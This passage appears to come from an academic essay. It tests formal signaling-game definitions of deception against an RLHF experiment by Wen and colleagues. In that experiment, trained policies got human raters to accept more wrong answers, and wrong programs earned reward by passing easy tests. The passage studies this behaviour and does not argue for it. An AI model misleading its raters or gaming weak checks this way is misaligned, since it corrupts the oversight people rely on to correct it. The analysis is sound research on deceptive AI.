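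Fallis and Lewis object that under McWhirter's definition, if every sender misleads in the same way, nobody departs from the average and so nobody counts as deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte report that McWhirter embraces this result for uniform populations. Yet McWhirter says in his dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, that his definition allows universal deception in equilibrium. The two claims are compatible if senders differ. For example, if half send m only in state 1 and the rest only in state 2, everyone who sends m misuses it.

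Misuse can also inform the receiver. In another of Fallis and Lewis's examples, three states are equally probable until the receiver gets a signal, which the population uses in a way that changes the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue sender uses the signal in the first two states and never in the third, so the probabilities based on the rogue's own use would be (1/2, 1/2, 0). When the first state is true, the rogue's signal is misuse, because the receiver gives the true state 2/5 instead of 1/2 and the false third state 1/5 instead of 0. But the receiver still ends up closer to the truth than before the signal.

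The uniform case could easily arise with language models. If all developers trained their models on similar rewards, the models' answers might become equally misleading, and none would then count as deceptive under this definition.

### The results, condition by condition

Two of the definitions depend on the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. Wen and colleagues don't report this share, but readers can work out how it changed. The error rate is the share of answers that were wrong but accepted *plus* the share that were right but rejected. The approval rate minus the share of correct answers is the first of these *minus* the second. Adding the two equations and halving gives

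wrong but accepted = ½ × (error rate + approval rate − correctness)

This avoids the problem with the published false-acceptance rates, which come from a special set of questions, because all three figures on the right describe the whole dataset. If correctness didn't change, the results are as follows.

| Change after RLHF, as a share of all answers | Task-specific run | General run | Programming run |
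|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | +10.8 points | +8.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Right answers accepted | −4.8 points | +1.0 point | −0.1 points |

A one-point change in correctness would alter each figure by only half a point.

In the next table, the trained policy is the sender, the raters are the receivers, and the policy's payoff is its training reward. For questions, one column takes the original results at face value, and the other accepts the critics' finding that the policy and the reward model were missing all or most of the passage. The results for programs are the same either way.

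| Definition | Condition | Questions, at face value | Questions, critique accepted | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms; Fallis and Lewis | The answer moves probabilities away from the truth | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Skyrms | The sender sends such answers systematically | Met | Met | Met |
| Skyrms | The sender does better than if the rater knew the truth | Not met | Not met | Not met |
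| Skyrms | The rater does worse than if the rater knew the truth | Met | Met | Met |
| Fallis and Lewis | Something reinforces the misleading answers | Not measured | Not measured | Met |
| Godfrey-Smith | More such answers would undermine the raters' response | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| McWhirter | Such answers are wrong more often than the average sender's | Met | Met | Met |
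| McWhirter | The sender does better than if the rater knew the truth | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Sobel; Lang and colleagues | The sender observes the state | Met | **Not met** | Met |
| Sobel | Another available message would have left the rater closer to the truth | Met | Met | Not measured |
| Lang and colleagues | Raters overestimate more than under the reference policy | Met | Met | Met |
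| Lang and colleagues | The policy's apparent value is higher | Met | Met | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | The rater's act brings the sender an actual or potential gain | Met | Met | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | The act is rational given the rater's belief | Met | Met | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | The rater's belief differs from the model's | Not measured | **Not met** | Not measured |

Some of these entries depend on how one reads the definition. Skyrms's condition on the sender's gain fails because the model received no payoff from the raters' verdicts. If approval counted as the model's payoff, the condition would be met in every case, since a rater who knew that an answer was wrong would reject it. The condition in the survey by Chen and colleagues is met only because it allows a *potential* gain, such as a developer releasing a model that raters like.

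Fallis and Lewis's condition holds for programs if a reward from any source counts as reinforcement. Wrong programs that passed the two easiest tests earned the highest possible reward, so training favours them, according to the formula for the best policy.

For McWhirter's misuse condition, the signal is an answer that raters accept, and the population consists of the two policies. In the general and programming runs, almost all of the additional answers that raters accepted were wrong. In the task-specific run, raters accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. In every run, therefore, an accepted answer was more likely to be wrong if it came from the trained policy than if it came from the other policy.

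The results for questions meet Sobel's condition because both policies produced arguments for the same wrong option, and fewer raters accepted the reference policy's argument. That argument would therefore have left at least some raters closer to the truth, and the trained policy could in principle have produced it. But the two policies produced different wrong programs, so nobody compared two presentations of the same program.

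### Could calibrated raters have made these mistakes?

Higher false acceptance doesn't by itself show that raters' credences got worse. In the invented example, raters who know exactly how often persuasive answers are right still accept all of them, because the odds slightly favour accepting.

Still, calibrated raters can't have a higher error rate, on average, than they would by giving every answer the same verdict. More than half of the answers they accept are right, so they would make more mistakes if they rejected everything. At least half of the answers they reject are wrong, so accepting everything wouldn't reduce their mistakes.

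About half of the answers in the task-specific run were right, so calibrated raters would be wrong at most 50% of the time, but the actual raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. About 35% of the programs were correct, so a rater who rejected every program unread would be wrong about 35% of the time, but raters who read and tested the trained policy's programs were wrong 45.7% of the time. With 250 answers per policy, the standard error is about 3 points, or somewhat more after reweighting, so chance probably doesn't explain either difference. The general run's 48.2% is within the limit, so calibrated raters could have produced it.

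This is good evidence that raters' credences were miscalibrated in two of the three runs. It doesn't show that the answers caused all of the miscalibration, because some raters might have leaned towards the wrong option based on the passage alone.

### Misleading answers from an informative policy

Even if one accepted answer misled a rater, the policy as a whole might still have been informative. In the first mating game, a low-quality male's display misleads the female, although displays in general help her identify high-quality males.

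Misleading answers can still count as deceptive even if the model's other answers are informative. Fallis and Lewis apply their definition to a signal sent in a particular state, and in their example the same amphibious females send both misleading and informative signals. Skyrms thought that deception could be universal, and offered a game to refute Kant's claim that it can't be. Fallis and Lewis reply that every signal in that game only rules out a false state, so none of them misleads.

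The objection limits what one can say about the policy, because "this policy gives some deceptive answers" is a weaker claim than "this policy leaves people worse informed". The task-specific run gives some support to the stronger claim, at least for these raters. If half of the answers are right, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones equals 1 − 2 × the error rate. That difference fell from +14 points before training to −17 after it, so the trained policy's wrong answers were more likely to be accepted than its right ones. In the general run, it fell from +18 to +4. A different receiver might still have learned something from the same answers, for example by checking every quotation.

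### Would raters adapt?

Raters didn't know which policy had written each answer, so the experiment may correspond to the period before people learn how the trained policy behaves. On Fallis and Lewis's account, the firefly's copied signal misled males only until they adapted to it. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* raises the worry that, on this account, deception would stop being deception as soon as its victims expected it.

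But adaptation doesn't always have this effect. In Fallis and Lewis's game with only two signals for three types of female, amphibious females pretend to be terrestrial 2/7 of the time. Learning this doesn't change the males' best response, so they continue to act on the signal, and it still misleads them when an amphibious female sends it. Poker players can likewise be deceived by opponents they know sometimes bluff.

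Raters could adapt by trusting persuasive answers less, which would correct their overconfidence but might not change any verdicts. They could also learn to check answers better. The programming raters mostly wrote simple tests, and a rater who discovered that the trained policy's programs often failed on large inputs could start including large inputs in the tests. This would reduce false acceptance as well as overconfidence.

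Both require feedback. If each program got one verdict, each programming rater judged about 50 programs, but Wen and colleagues don't describe telling raters during the main experiment which of their verdicts were right. Repeated exposure without that information would probably teach them little. Ordinary users may also never find out that an answer they accepted was wrong. Even if people do adapt, developers may retrain the model on their new judgments, and they might then have to adapt again.

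I would expect repeated exposure with feedback to shrink the effect, but not to remove every misleading answer.

### Better style or selection for misleading answers?

Higher reward and higher false acceptance could have a common cause. If training improved the policy's writing, that might have raised both the reward and the raters' acceptance of false answers, even if misleading anyone did nothing to increase the reward. Birch (2019) argues in *Altruistic Deception* that a sender deceives only by strategically exploiting the receiver, and better writing alone doesn't seem to be exploitation.

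But a general improvement in style should have led raters to accept right answers more often too. In the figures above, nearly all of the increase in acceptance was for wrong answers. Raters accepted right answers hardly more often in the general and programming runs, and less often in the task-specific run.

This does not rule out a narrower version of the style explanation. If clumsy arguments had lowered approval of wrong answers more than of right ones, removing clumsiness everywhere would mostly help the wrong answers, even if the reward model never rewarded an answer for being misleading.

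The programs are harder to explain by a preference for good style, because the two-test rule had no such preference and the trained policy's code became harder to read. Wrong programs earned the reward by passing easy tests, and raters used similar tests to judge them, so the feature that earned the reward probably also misled the raters. Correct programs also pass easy tests, so training selected for passing those tests rather than for being wrong. But Fallis and Lewis's definition requires only that something reinforce the misleading signal in the state where it misleads.

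### What changes if the critique is right

Accepting the critique changes only two entries in the table, both for questions. The policy usually couldn't observe which option was right, so the experiment no longer fits the setting in which Sobel and Lang et al. define their terms. Without enough of the passage, the policy probably also had no belief about which option was right. The third condition in the survey requires the rater's belief to differ from the policy's, so it fails on most questions.

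A third entry would nearly change under Skyrms's reading of probability, which doesn't depend on what receivers believe. On that reading, most of the wrong answers were hardly misinformation, however much they affected the raters, because the policy's answers barely depended on the state.

The other entries stay the same because the critics don't dispute the raters' verdicts. The critique even makes one unmeasured condition, the reinforcement of misleading answers, more plausible, because the reward model had no passage to check the answers against.

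A policy trained with the whole passage could observe the state, but every condition in the table that depends on raters' verdicts would become "not measured", because no human rated the answers of the critics' corrected policy. In the original experiment, only the programming run would still fully meet any of the definitions. It meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require that the model gain from the raters' mistakes or that anyone record what the raters believed beforehand.
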